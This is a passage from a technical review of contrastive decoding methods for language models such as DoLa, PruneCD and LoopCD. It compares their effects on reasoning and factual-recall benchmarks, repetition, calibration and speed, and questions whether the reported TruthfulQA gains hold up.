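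The recall tests also differ from GSM8K in two ways, since they ask for facts instead of calculations and the model answers them without writing out steps. Removing the written steps from GSM8K, or adding them to TriviaQA, could separate the two effects. O'Brien and Lewis tried only the first, and contrastive decoding then gave no consistent improvement. Part of the difference in results between the benchmarks may therefore come from the format of the answer rather than the kind of knowledge it needs.

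### What changes in the written solutions

O'Brien and Lewis analyzed 26,000 sampled solutions to find the source of the GSM8K gain. With contrastive decoding, 51.1% were correct, compared with 44.6% without it. The solutions were almost the same length (217 characters against 215) and followed the expected format equally often, so longer reasoning or better formatting can't explain the gain. The contrastive solutions did repeat fewer words from the question. Copying the question adds nothing to a solution, and small models may do it more, in which case subtracting their scores would discourage it. Reduced copying is a plausible cause of the gain, but the study shows only that copying fell while accuracy rose. The solutions did not differ significantly in an automatic assessment of reasoning quality.

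The researchers also sorted the errors on 100 problems by hand:

| Main error | Plain | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 22 | 20 |
| Misunderstood problem | 24 | 21 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 8 |
| Excessive repetition | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 54 | 52 |

They conclude that the contrast improves logical reasoning but causes more arithmetic slips. The sample is too small to establish this, because differences of two or three problems could easily arise by chance. The total also fell by only two, whereas the results on the full test would imply a drop of about six.

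A separate test supports the claim about arithmetic. On bare multiplications and subtractions with numbers of up to four digits, the contrast lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 points at all four model sizes. Better calculation therefore doesn't explain the improvement on GSM8K. Like a trivia question, a bare arithmetic problem requires the model to produce one correct answer with no intermediate steps.

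Removing the worked steps from the GSM8K prompt reduced LLaMA-65B's score without contrastive decoding to 13.5%. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the problems then become too hard for the expert, leaving little difference between expert and amateur for contrastive decoding to use. Another possibility is that contrastive decoding helps by influencing choices between steps, such as what to work out next, and that these choices don't arise when the prompt has no steps.

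### How weak the amateur has to be

The 1.5B amateur raised LLaMA-65B's GSM8K score, but the fully trained 7B amateur lowered it slightly, to 49.9%. LLaMA-7B is too capable to be a good amateur here even though it solves only about one GSM8K problem in nine, because a model can predict most steps of a solution well and still make an error somewhere. When the amateur assigns high probability to a good step, subtracting its score penalizes that step.

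An amateur model's size alone does not determine how well it works. Partly trained checkpoints of the same 7B model, even one from 23% of the way through training, worked as well as the 1.5B amateur. O'Brien and Lewis interpret this to mean that the contrast emphasises what a model learns late in training.

They also tried LLaMA-65B as its own amateur, using a prompt full of incorrect worked examples. This raised the score by only one point, to 52.0%. The incorrect examples had not weakened the model enough, as it still solved 41.3% of the problems with them in its prompt. *LightReasoner* (2025), which uses small models to improve the reasoning of large ones, likewise states that contrastive decoding requires a sufficiently large gap in capability.

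Chuang and colleagues had much less success with two-model contrast. Contrasting the 65B model with LLaMA-7B as the amateur lowered its GSM8K score from 51.2% to 44.0%. They then tried amateurs of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters from two other families, OpenLLaMA and Sheared-LLaMA. The smallest ones worked better than LLaMA-7B, but most combinations did no better than plain decoding, and only the 33B expert improved on it.

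The strength of the subtraction probably explains much of the disagreement. Chuang and colleagues subtracted the amateur at full weight, and O'Brien and Lewis's 65B score fell below plain decoding when they raised $\beta$ to 1, even with the 1.5B amateur. The training text may matter too, since OpenLLaMA is an independent reproduction of LLaMA and Sheared-LLaMA is a cut-down version of a later model. O'Brien and Lewis's amateur was trained on the same text as its expert, but its weights are not public, so other researchers can't repeat the main result exactly.

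Their evidence beyond LLaMA is slight. With FLAN-T5 models of 11 billion and 80 million parameters, GSM8K accuracy rose from 16.4% to 17.4% at best. A gain of one percentage point could be due to chance on a test of 1,319 problems.

### Earlier layers, pruned models and earlier loops

DoLa's early layer is a much weaker reasoner than LLaMA-7B, and Chuang and colleagues give this as the reason why DoLa helps where their two-model contrast did harm:

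| Model | StrategyQA: plain | StrategyQA: 7B amateur | StrategyQA: DoLa | GSM8K: plain | GSM8K: 7B amateur | GSM8K: DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 60.1 | n/a | 64.1 | 10.8 | n/a | 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 66.6 | 60.3 | 67.6 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 69.9 | 66.7 | 72.1 | 33.8 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 70.5 | 70.5 | 72.9 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 54.0 |

DoLa raised StrategyQA scores by one to four points. Its GSM8K gains of one to three points are less certain, because a single score has a standard error of up to 1.4 points. MPT-7B gained 0.8 points on StrategyQA and lost 0.3 on GSM8K. These results also depend on the repetition penalty, which raised DoLa's scores on both tests but lowered those of plain decoding.

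The StrategyQA gain has not carried over reliably to newer models. Yu and colleagues compared DoLa with PruneCD, which subtracts a copy of the model with a few layers removed:

| Model | StrategyQA: greedy | StrategyQA: DoLa | StrategyQA: PruneCD | GSM8K: greedy | GSM8K: DoLa | GSM8K: PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 67.0 | 68.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 70.6 |
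| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 59.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 36.4 | 39.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73.7 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 54.1 |

DoLa lowered StrategyQA accuracy by two points or more in the two largest models and changed GSM8K accuracy by about a point at most. PruneCD improved every score. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 1.1 on StrategyQA and 0.5 on TriviaQA. Yu and colleagues had chosen the layers by their effect on TruthfulQA, but the contrast improved mathematics far more than recall. The 8B model's GSM8K gain was just as large when they used one contrast strength for all tests and chose the number of layers using TruthfulQA.

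*LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) applies a related method to looped language models, which pass the hidden state through the same few layers repeatedly. It subtracts the predictions after an early loop from those after the last. GSM8K accuracy rose from 33.2% to 36.6% in Huginn, which has 32 loops, and from 78.7% to 81.1% in Ouro-1.4B, which has four. StrategyQA accuracy rose by 1.2 and 2.8 points, respectively.

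The best loop to subtract was again one that had made some progress but not too much. On Huginn, at a fixed strength, subtracting loop 8 gave 36.4% on GSM8K, loop 16 gave 33.5%, and loop 20 gave 32.9%, which was slightly worse than no subtraction.

### One decision or many

An amateur often knows a common fact as well as the expert does, and that could explain why the same subtraction improves multi-step solutions and harms single answers. Suppose the question asks which river flows through Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade. The expert gives "Danube" a probability of 0.45 and "Sava", another river at Belgrade, 0.30. The amateur has read about the Danube many times and gives it 0.50, but it has seldom met the Sava and gives that 0.08. At $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are

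$$0.45 \left(\frac{0.45}{0.50}\right)^{0.5} = 0.43 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.30 \left(\frac{0.30}{0.08}\right)^{0.5} = 0.58,$$

so the answer changes to "Sava". This is what Chang and colleagues call obvious blindness, here at a mild contrast strength. Trivia questions often have well-known answers, so it may happen regularly.

In a multi-step solution, the amateur's typical faults are different. It may restate the question, skip a step or give a final answer too soon. The expert shares these tendencies to a lesser degree, which is the situation where subtraction helps. Small improvements also compound. If a solution has six decisive steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole solution is right with probability

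$$0.90^6 = 0.53, \qquad \text{while} \qquad 0.92^6 = 0.61.$$

A change of two points per step becomes a change of eight points per reasoning problem. A trivia question has roughly one decisive step, so the change stays at two points.

Room for improvement could also matter. If TriviaQA's true baseline is near 86%, a method that changes answers has many more correct ones to spoil than wrong ones to fix. But this can't be the whole explanation, because PruneCD gained much more on GSM8K, where the 8B model started at 77%, than on TriviaQA, where it started at 67%.

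LoopCD provides some evidence that subtraction harms predictions the amateur already gets right. Yu and colleagues divided Huginn's tokens into easy ones, for which the prediction becomes steadily more confident with each loop, and hard ones, for which the model becomes confident early and later changes its prediction. Applying the contrast only to hard tokens, about 11% of the total, gave 2.5 points of the full 3.2-point gain on GSM8K. Applying it only to numbers among the hard tokens raised accuracy by 0.8 points, while applying it only to numbers among the easy ones lowered it by 0.7. These last two differences are only suggestive, since each represents about ten problems, but they fit the idea that subtraction helps where an early prediction was wrong and may do harm where the model had already settled on the right number.

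No one has tested the explanation directly for facts. A simple test would be to sort the TriviaQA questions by whether the amateur model can answer them alone. If the explanation is right, the losses should be concentrated among the questions the amateur can answer, but O'Brien and Lewis did not report their results this way.

### Models trained to reason

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long reasoning before answering. The model receives a reward when its final answer is correct and gradually learns to check its work and try alternatives. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, asked whether the effects of this training could be transferred from a small model to a larger one. They used the proxy-tuning formula, with the small model before and after reinforcement learning as the untuned and tuned models.

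The researchers first measured how much such training changes a model's choice of tokens. They took a trained 32B model's solutions to 50 mathematics problems and fed them to its base model one token at a time. The base model's first choice matched the trained model's token at 95.2% of positions. Most disagreements occurred at words that start a check, a new approach or a return to an earlier step. The researchers take this as evidence that the training mainly brings out abilities the base model already has.

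The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-32B, with the small models' own scores for comparison. MATH500 is a sample from MATH, and AIME is a competition for strong school students.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B base | 68.6 | 3.3 | 93.1 |
| 7B trained | 76.3 | 15.6 | 91.9 |
| 32B base with the 7B difference | 79.0 | 16.4 | 94.4 |
| 14B trained | 78.2 | 14.4 | 94.6 |
| 32B base with the 14B difference | 80.7 | 18.3 | 95.3 |
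| 32B trained | 81.3 | 27.6 | 95.7 |

With the 14B difference, the base model closes 95% of the gap to the trained model on MATH500. As with proxy-tuning, much of that comes from the small model, since the trained 14B model would close about three quarters of the gap by itself. The combination did beat both of its parts on all three tests. On AIME, it still fell nine points short of direct training. (The base scores come from single greedy runs and the others from averages over 32 samples, and AIME has only 30 problems, so the base model's 3.3% is one correct answer.)

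The transfer also worked in the Llama family. Adding the difference from an 8B model raised Llama-3.1-70B's GSM8K score from 56.1% to 82.2%, although Ouyang and colleagues note that the small model had been trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) reports a similar transfer from a much smaller guide. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters gave Qwen2.5-32B a relative gain of 21.5% over six tests of mathematics, science and coding, which would raise a score of 40% to about 49%. An earlier version of the paper reports a relative gain of 26% on four mathematics datasets, but 13% over the base model when the transferred skill came from reinforcement learning.

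In all these cases, the large model had no reasoning training of its own. Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, applied a contrast to a model that did, Qwen3-32B, with the aim of shortening its reasoning. A 0.6B model reads the text so far under two instructions, one to answer directly and one to double-check everything. The method computes

$$s_i = z_i + 5\,(z_i^{\text{brief}} - z_i^{\text{verbose}}),$$

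and restricts the choice to tokens that the large model already considers likely. Over seven tests of mathematics, science and programming, this removed 31% of the reasoning tokens, and accuracy changed from 70.8% to 69.9%, which Luo and Chen regard as unchanged. Most of the text removed came after the model had first reached the correct answer. The result shows that a contrast can still change how a reasoning-trained model works. It doesn't show that one can make such a model more accurate.

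As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the more direct test of subtracting a weaker model from a reasoning-trained one and measuring both mathematics and factual recall. The outcome is hard to predict because written reasoning helps such models recall facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but could not state directly, compared with less than 20% of facts they had not encoded. Contrastive decoding might therefore recover more facts if it improved the reasoning, or lose some if it cut the reasoning short.

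## Effects on repetition, fluency, diversity, calibration and speed

A contrastive method changes the score of every token, including the many unrelated to facts. It can therefore make text more repetitive or less fluent, distort the model's confidence in its answers, and slow generation. DoLa's tests also use a penalty on repeated words, which changes the scores a second time and makes some of its results harder to interpret.

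### The repetition penalty

Chuang and colleagues considered that subtracting an early layer might damage grammar, because they associate the lower layers with linguistic knowledge. They saw no such damage. However, DoLa sometimes repeated sentences it had already written, especially in long chains of reasoning. They therefore added a penalty that Keskar and colleagues had introduced in 2019. If token $i$ already occurs in the text, the usual implementation replaces its score $z_i$ with

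$$z_i' = \begin{cases} z_i/\theta & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ \theta z_i & \text{if } z_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ is 1.2, so either case lowers the score.

DoLa tends to produce repetitive text, which is surprising because autocontrastive decoding greatly reduced repetition in GPT-2 Medium. The choice of amateur may explain the difference. Gera and colleagues trained an output head for their middle layer, whose predictions were probably even more repetitive than the final layer's. On reasoning tasks, DoLa subtracts the predictions of a layer in the lowest part of LLaMA. A layer that low may not yet detect repetition, and if only later layers do, the subtraction strengthens it.

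The penalty helped DoLa and harmed plain decoding on StrategyQA and GSM8K. It also slightly improved two-model contrast, but not enough to match plain decoding. It harms plain decoding partly because a correct solution often has to repeat a number. In the earlier example of the baker who fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50, the model writes that 6 × 12 = 72, and then has to write "72" again to subtract 50. Suppose "72" now has a logit of 20 and "70" has one of 17, which makes "72" twenty times as likely. The penalty reduces the logit of "72" to 16.7, so greedy decoding writes "70".

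DoLa's mask can prevent this error if the software applies it before the penalty. Since "70" has less than a tenth of the probability of "72", the mask removes it, and "72" is still chosen. The penalty then affects only choices where the mask leaves more than one candidate. The mask may also preserve some unwanted repetition, because a model caught in a loop usually gives the next word a very high probability.

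The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. As log-probabilities, the two scores in the example are −0.05 and −3.05. The penalty changes −0.05 to −0.06, so "72" keeps nearly all of its lead. DoLa's scores are log ratios, usually a few units in size, so a penalty of 1.2 can be much milder for DoLa than for plain decoding from raw logits.

The repetition penalty makes it difficult to compare DoLa fairly with plain decoding. Using it for both methods puts plain decoding at a disadvantage, while omitting it from both puts DoLa at a disadvantage. Chuang and colleagues' plain-decoding scores on GSM8K are within 1.4 points of O'Brien and Lewis's for the same models, which suggests that Chuang and colleagues ran plain decoding without the penalty. If so, they compared each method at its better setting, but the difference in scores reflects both DoLa and the penalty. Since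 DoLa's gains on these tests were only one to four points, the penalty could account for much of them.

The repetition penalty may also affect TruthfulQA results. The usual implementation also penalises tokens that occur in the prompt, and the TruthfulQA prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment", so the penalty alone could make the model refuse less often. It cannot affect the multiple-choice scores, which Chuang and colleagues computed without it.

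### Grammar, coherence and variety

To rate the quality of DoLa's text, Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to 80 general questions. They told it to consider grammar and cohesion and to ignore factual accuracy. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Model | Plain | DoLa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.44 | 6.96 | +0.52 |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.06 | 7.98 | +0.92 |
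| LLaMA-33B | 6.89 | 7.84 | +0.95 |
| LLaMA-65B | 8.04 | 8.01 | −0.03 |

DoLa clearly didn't make the text less fluent, and it seems to have made it more fluent in the three smaller models. But the repetition penalty may also have contributed to these gains. In one printed example, LLaMA-33B generates a numbered list about a world in which Columbus never reached the Americas, and its points repeatedly end with the remark that this "would have changed the course of history". A repetition penalty discourages such repetition with or without a contrast between layers.

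Yu and colleagues used the same questions to test PruneCD on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge. They presented each pair of answers in both orders, since such judges can favour an answer because of its position. PruneCD won 111 of the 160 comparisons with greedy decoding and lost 28. Against DoLa, it won 83 and lost 39. PruneCD therefore probably produces better answers than greedy decoding, but GPT-4o judged the answers as a whole, so fluency may not be the reason.

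Variety is easier to measure. Hashimoto and colleagues calculated Distinct-2, the share of two-token sequences in an output that differ from one another:

| Decoding | Llama 2 7B Chat: translation | Llama 2 7B Chat: code | Llama 3 8B: translation | Llama 3 8B: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 93.5 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Contrastive search | 94.8 | 84.6 | 96.5 | 89.0 |
| Two-model contrast | 88.7 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 88.2 |
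| DoLa | 88.8 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 88.1 |

DoLa and two-model contrast both produced less varied text than greedy decoding, which supports Chuang and colleagues' observation about repetition. On TriviaQA, whose answers are short, DoLa's variety hardly differed from greedy decoding's. Longer outputs naturally contain more repetition, so longer answers could explain part of the drop in variety. In a third model, Zephyr 7B, DoLa changed the variety score by no more than 0.1 points on any task.

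Contrastive search fits this pattern because it discourages repetition directly. From the five or six most likely tokens, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,p(i) - \alpha \max_j \cos(h_i, h_j),$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state for the candidate token, $h_j$ are those of earlier tokens, and $\alpha$ is here a weight, set to 0.6. A subtraction discourages a repeated word only if the amateur favours that word more than the expert does.

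Su and Xu (2022) found that contrastive search produced slightly more varied text than two-model contrast on news (93.7% against 91.6%) and Wikipedia (89.4% against 88.0%), and clearly more varied text on stories (93.1% against 86.4%). It also scored higher on coherence, measured as the average log-probability that another model, OPT-2.7B, assigns to the text. This measure alone is a poor guide to quality, because greedy decoding scored highest despite looping endlessly. Su and Xu suggest that readers prefer text that is both varied and coherent, which fits their raters' preference for contrastive search.

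### Following instructions in an encoder-decoder model

Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025) applied DoLa to FLAN-T5, a Google model family, in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*. Unlike LLaMA, FLAN-T5 has one network, the encoder, that reads the whole prompt and another, the decoder, that writes the answer using the encoder's output at every layer. They tested it on IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check, such as to include a certain keyword.

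An undated student draft with the same main title, *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, also gives results for MemoTrap, the test that asks for an unfamiliar ending to a proverb. The table shows accuracy on both tests:

| Model | IFEval: plain | IFEval: DoLa | MemoTrap: plain | MemoTrap: DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 Small | 20.4 | 22.9 | 67.9 | 49.0 |
| FLAN-T5 Base | 26.4 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 11.5 |
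| FLAN-T5 Large | 26.9 | 26.7 | 58.2 | 52.2 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | 28.8 | 25.3 | 87.3 | 81.5 |

DoLa changed overall results on IFEval only slightly, but it made all four models better at including required keywords and worse at beginning or ending with a required text. One keyword task required the word "lacking" in an explanation of a machine-learning method. At one point in FLAN-T5 Large's answer, this word ranked 5,585th at layer 8, 180th at layer 22 and fifth at the final layer. DoLa moved it to first place. Choosing "lacking" there was useful, but other words could also have been correct because the instruction allowed it anywhere in the answer.

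Another prompt asked for a blog post ending with "Naomi thanks you for reading." Plain FLAN-T5 XL wrote only that sentence, which satisfied the automatic check. With DoLa, the model wrote an actual post about a hockey team but left out the required ending. GPT-4 rated the post 7.5 out of 10 and the single sentence 5.5. Sun and colleagues suggest that both layers contained the required ending, so the subtraction did not strengthen it but did strengthen the natural-sounding prose to which only the final layer gave high probability.

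They attribute the mixed results to the decoder's repeated use of the encoder's output, which makes its intermediate predictions change abruptly. For "lacking", the divergence was unexpectedly greatest at layer 22, just before the end of the 24-layer decoder, whereas in LLaMA-7B DoLa mostly picked the lowest layer available.

The MemoTrap losses are more consistent and fit Bi and colleagues' finding that DoLa makes a model rely more on its memory and less on its prompt. These results come from a draft, and the models did not all answer in the same format, so the differences between model sizes mean little. Some outputs in the draft remained repetitive despite a repetition penalty of 1.2.

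### Confidence after a subtraction

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 should be right. Ordinary token probabilities are an imperfect guide to correctness, but they do estimate how likely each token is to come next. A contrastive score measures how much more likely a token is under the expert than under the amateur. The softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, but they are still not probabilities of being right.

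Suppose a question asks where an obscure painter was born, and the model hesitates between four Polish towns. The early layer gives Tarnów a low probability simply because the name is rarer. The numbers are invented:

| Town | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lublin | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Kielce | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Radom | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
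| Tarnów | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.61 |

The final layer assigned nearly equal probabilities to four towns. After the subtraction, the town that had been the least likely of the four has a probability of 0.61. If the original probabilities were well calibrated, that answer would be right only one time in five.

DoLa can also understate a model's confidence. If the final and early layers both give three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, every ratio of final to early probability is 1, so DoLa gives each token a probability of one third, even though both layers strongly favored the first token.

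The mask alone also raises confidence. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.40, three have 0.10 each, and the other 0.30 is spread over tokens that the mask removes. The softmax divides the remaining probabilities by 0.70, so the top token rises to 0.57 even if the early layer is uniform and does not affect the order.

Hashimoto and colleagues studied whether confidence scores remain useful for spotting bad outputs. They tested chat models on TriviaQA, news summaries, German-to-English translation and 164 programming problems. They measured uncertainty by the negative log-probability of the whole output and, separately, by the average entropy of its token distributions. They evaluated each measure with the prediction-rejection ratio, which compares the gain in average quality from discarding the most uncertain outputs first with the gain from discarding the worst outputs first. A score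 of 100 is ideal, and a negative score means that worse outputs tend to receive lower uncertainty scores.

These are the results for the first measure. The translation column uses COMET, an automatic quality score.

| Decoding | Llama 2 7B Chat: TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B Chat: translation | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B: translation | Zephyr 7B: TriviaQA | Zephyr 7B: translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
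| Greedy | 63.0 | 46.5 | 20.8 | 82.3 | 64.9 | 81.7 |
| Contrastive search | 63.7 | 42.0 | 16.9 | 84.9 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Two-model contrast | 16.0 | 54.2 | 17.8 | −57.1 | n/a | n/a |
| DoLa | 61.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 | 77.0 | 63.9 | 84.5 |
| SLED | −12.7 | −61.4 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |

On TriviaQA, DoLa's confidence was slightly less reliable than greedy decoding's in all three models. It was also less reliable in three further models, with the largest drop in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, from 71.4 to 65.0. On translation, DoLa did better than greedy decoding in two of the three models shown. All methods did badly on the programming problems, where every score in these three models was negative except Llama 3 8B's with a variant of beam search.

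The ratio measures only whether the outputs are in the right order. A method could double the confidence of every answer and still score well, so the averages also matter. With DoLa, the average token entropy on TriviaQA fell from 0.13 to 0.05 in Llama 2, from 0.80 to 0.41 in Llama 3 and from 0.44 to 0.26 in Zephyr. Answer quality hardly changed in the two Llama models, at 11.6 against 11.4 for Llama 2 and 5.9 against 5.8 for Llama 3 on a scale of 100. DoLa thus made the Llama models look much more certain without making them noticeably more accurate. A system that passes doubtful answers to a person would need a new threshold to avoid letting more wrong answers through.

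The mask may fully explain Zephyr's results. DoLa reduced entropy by 40% but left the variety of the text almost unchanged, as one would expect if it rarely changed the chosen word. A nearly uniform early layer combined with the mask would have this effect. Zephyr is a tuned version of Mistral-7B, for which four different rules for choosing the early layer gave nearly identical TruthfulQA scores.

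Two-model contrast was much less reliable. Its TriviaQA score fell to 16.0 in Llama 2 and was −21.9 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 67.6 for greedy decoding. The setup may be partly responsible. Hashimoto and colleagues' printed formula weights the expert by $1-\beta$ instead of the usual $1+\beta$. If their code does the same, the amateur counted more than twice as much as the expert at the $\beta$ of 0.7 they used for Llama 2 on TriviaQA. The quality of those answers also fell by more than half.

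SLED's negative ratios probably come from the unnormalised scores mentioned earlier. A constant error in the scores would not affect the entropy, but SLED also did badly on the entropy measure, scoring 7.8 on TriviaQA against 49.1 for greedy decoding.

Contrastive search had the best ratio on average, though its lead over greedy decoding was small. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute this to its lower repetition, since a model that repeats itself becomes overconfident. DoLa already computes the final layer's ordinary probabilities, so a program could choose words by the contrastive score and measure confidence with the ordinary probabilities. This would avoid the distortion in the examples above, although the ordinary probabilities can also be badly calibrated.

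### Time and memory

DoLa runs the model only once per token, so its main extra work is applying the output head to the candidate layers. Chuang and colleagues measured the time per token with one prompt at a time:

| Model | Plain (ms) | DoLa (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 45.4 | 48.0 | 1.06 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 83.1 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-33B | 146.7 | 156.7 | 1.07 |
| LLaMA-65B | 321.6 | 324.9 | 1.01 |

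Yu and colleagues found a larger slowdown in open-ended TruthfulQA, from 35.8 to 30.8 tokens a second, so each token took 1.16 times as long. A larger vocabulary may be one reason. LLaMA-7B's output head has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 2% of the model's parameters, and applying it to eight more layers adds about 16% to the multiplications. Llama-3.1-8B's head has 128,256 rows of the same length, so applying it to eight more layers adds about 52%. The delay is smaller than these figures suggest, because a graphics processor handling one prompt at a time mostly fetches parameters from memory, and several layers can share one copy of the head.

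PruneCD was slightly faster than DoLa, at 33.7 tokens a second, although it runs almost the whole model twice. It processes the full and pruned versions together as a batch of two, so the processor fetches most parameters only once. This advantage should shrink on a server that is already processing many prompts together, because the extra computation uses capacity that other users need. Yu and colleagues also warn that very large batches may require noticeably more memory.

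DoLa needs little extra memory. Peak memory rose from 13,234 to 13,386 megabytes for LLaMA-7B and from 25,511 to 25,675 megabytes for LLaMA-13B.

A separate amateur takes more time and memory, depending on its size relative to the expert's. Chuang and colleagues' measurements give a rough estimate for their two-model setup, in which LLaMA-7B is the amateur. It occupies 12.9 gigabytes of memory, about half as much as LLaMA-13B and a tenth as much as LLaMA-65B. If the two models run one after the other, the amateur adds 45.4 milliseconds per token, which multiplies the time by about 1.6 for the 13B expert and 1.14 for the 65B one. A much smaller amateur reduces both the delay and the memory use. Running the models at the same time on separate processors can eliminate most of the delay, but it doesn't save memory.

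## Do the reported truthfulness gains hold up?

Later tests confirm part of what Chuang and colleagues reported for DoLa. On LLaMA-7B, the multiple-choice gains on TruthfulQA remain under stricter scoring, although one shrinks by half, but in most newer models the gains disappear. In open-ended answers, much of the gain came from questions that the plain model had declined to answer. On plain factual questions, DoLa has changed accuracy by about two points at most.

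### The missing softmax

For multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and for no other test, Chuang and colleagues left out DoLa's final softmax because the results were better without it. They report both versions for LLaMA-7B:

| Decoding | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with the softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| DoLa without the softmax | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |

The omission accounts for half of the gain in MC2 and 30% of the gain in MC3, but almost none of the gain in MC1. Choosing a scoring rule by its results on the test inflates those results, so the middle row is the fairer measure. That row still supports DoLa, because a rise of six points in MC1 on 817 questions is unlikely to be chance. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran the same model with the softmax and got the same three scores after rounding.

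A short calculation shows what the softmax changes. For token $a_j$ of an answer, let $r_j$ be the ratio of its final-layer probability to its early-layer probability, and let $Z_j$ be the sum of these ratios over all candidate tokens:

$$r_j = \frac{q_N(a_j)}{q_M(a_j)}, \qquad Z_j = \sum_i \frac{q_N(i)}{q_M(i)}.$$

The softmax turns the score $\log r_j$ into the probability $r_j / Z_j$. For an answer of $T$ tokens, it follows that

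$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log r_j = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \log \frac{r_j}{Z_j} + \sum_{j=1}^{T} \log Z_j.$$

The left side is the score without the softmax, and the first sum on the right is the score with it, so leaving out the softmax adds $\log Z_j$ for every token. If no token is masked, this bonus is never negative. No early-layer probability exceeds one, so the ratios add up to at least the sum of the final layer's probabilities, which is one. When the early layer is uniform, $Z_j$ equals the vocabulary size, which gives the bonus of 11.76 per token calculated earlier for Llama 3.1. For the original LLaMA models, which have a 32,000-token vocabulary, the bonus is 10.4.

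Longer answers collect more of these bonuses. In one of Sun's worked cases, a false answer of four tokens scored higher than three true answers of 9 to 13 tokens. A bonus of 10.4 per token would add 52 more to even the shortest true answer than to the false one, which would reverse almost any difference in likelihood. Da Silva and colleagues also warn of a length bias that can favor longer or shorter answers, depending on the signs of the scores.

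The mask could counteract the bonus for length, because Chuang and colleagues describe giving each masked token a score of −1,000, and a long answer has more chances to contain one. However, the mask seems to have been switched off in a later run of DoLa by Sakai and colleagues, who followed the same protocol. People wrote the true answers, so many of their words should fall below the mask's threshold, a tenth of the top token's probability. A penalty of 1,000 that hit one true answer and missed another would produce a standard deviation in the hundreds, but the true answers' scores on LLaMA-33B had a deviation of only 31.3. If the mask was off, nothing offset the bonus for length in this run.

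The bonus raises a truthfulness score only if TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be longer than its false ones. LLaMA-7B's results show little sign that the bonus helped the best answers, since MC1 is nearly the same with and without the softmax. Results for other models give more reason to suspect that the bonus raised their scores.

### Newer models

On a poster about DoLa, Chuang and colleagues say that the method generalises to new models and tasks. Da Silva and colleagues tested this on ten models from seven families, always with the softmax. They first compared four ranges of candidate layers and then six settings of the mask, and report the combination with the highest MC1 for TruthfulQA and the highest accuracy for FACTOR. That choice should favour DoLa, because plain decoding has no settings to choose from. Each cell gives the plain score first and DoLa's second:

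| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 / 32 | 41 / 52 | 19 / 28 | 58 / 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 / 26 | 37 / 52 | 18 / 23 | 51 / 48 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 / 25 | 40 / 40 | 19 / 19 | 67 / 67 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 / 29 | 43 / 44 | 21 / 21 | 72 / 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 / 34 | 54 / 54 | 27 / 27 | 83 / 82 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 / 32 | 48 / 48 | 24 / 24 | 76 / 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 / 32 | 49 / 49 | 24 / 24 | 76 / 76 |
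| Llama 3 70B | 35 / 35 | 56 / 56 | 28 / 28 | 85 / 86 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 / 37 | 58 / 51 | 30 / 30 | 69 / 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 / 39 | 63 / 46 | 33 / 30 | 82 / 82 |

Only LLaMA-7B and Pythia gained clearly on TruthfulQA, and Pythia lost three points on FACTOR. Qwen 2 72B lost five points on TruthfulQA's MC1 and 17 on MC2. For four models, DoLa changed none of the three TruthfulQA scores. This would happen if the early layer's predictions were nearly uniform, because one of the six mask settings removes no tokens, and subtracting a uniform layer then leaves every probability unchanged.

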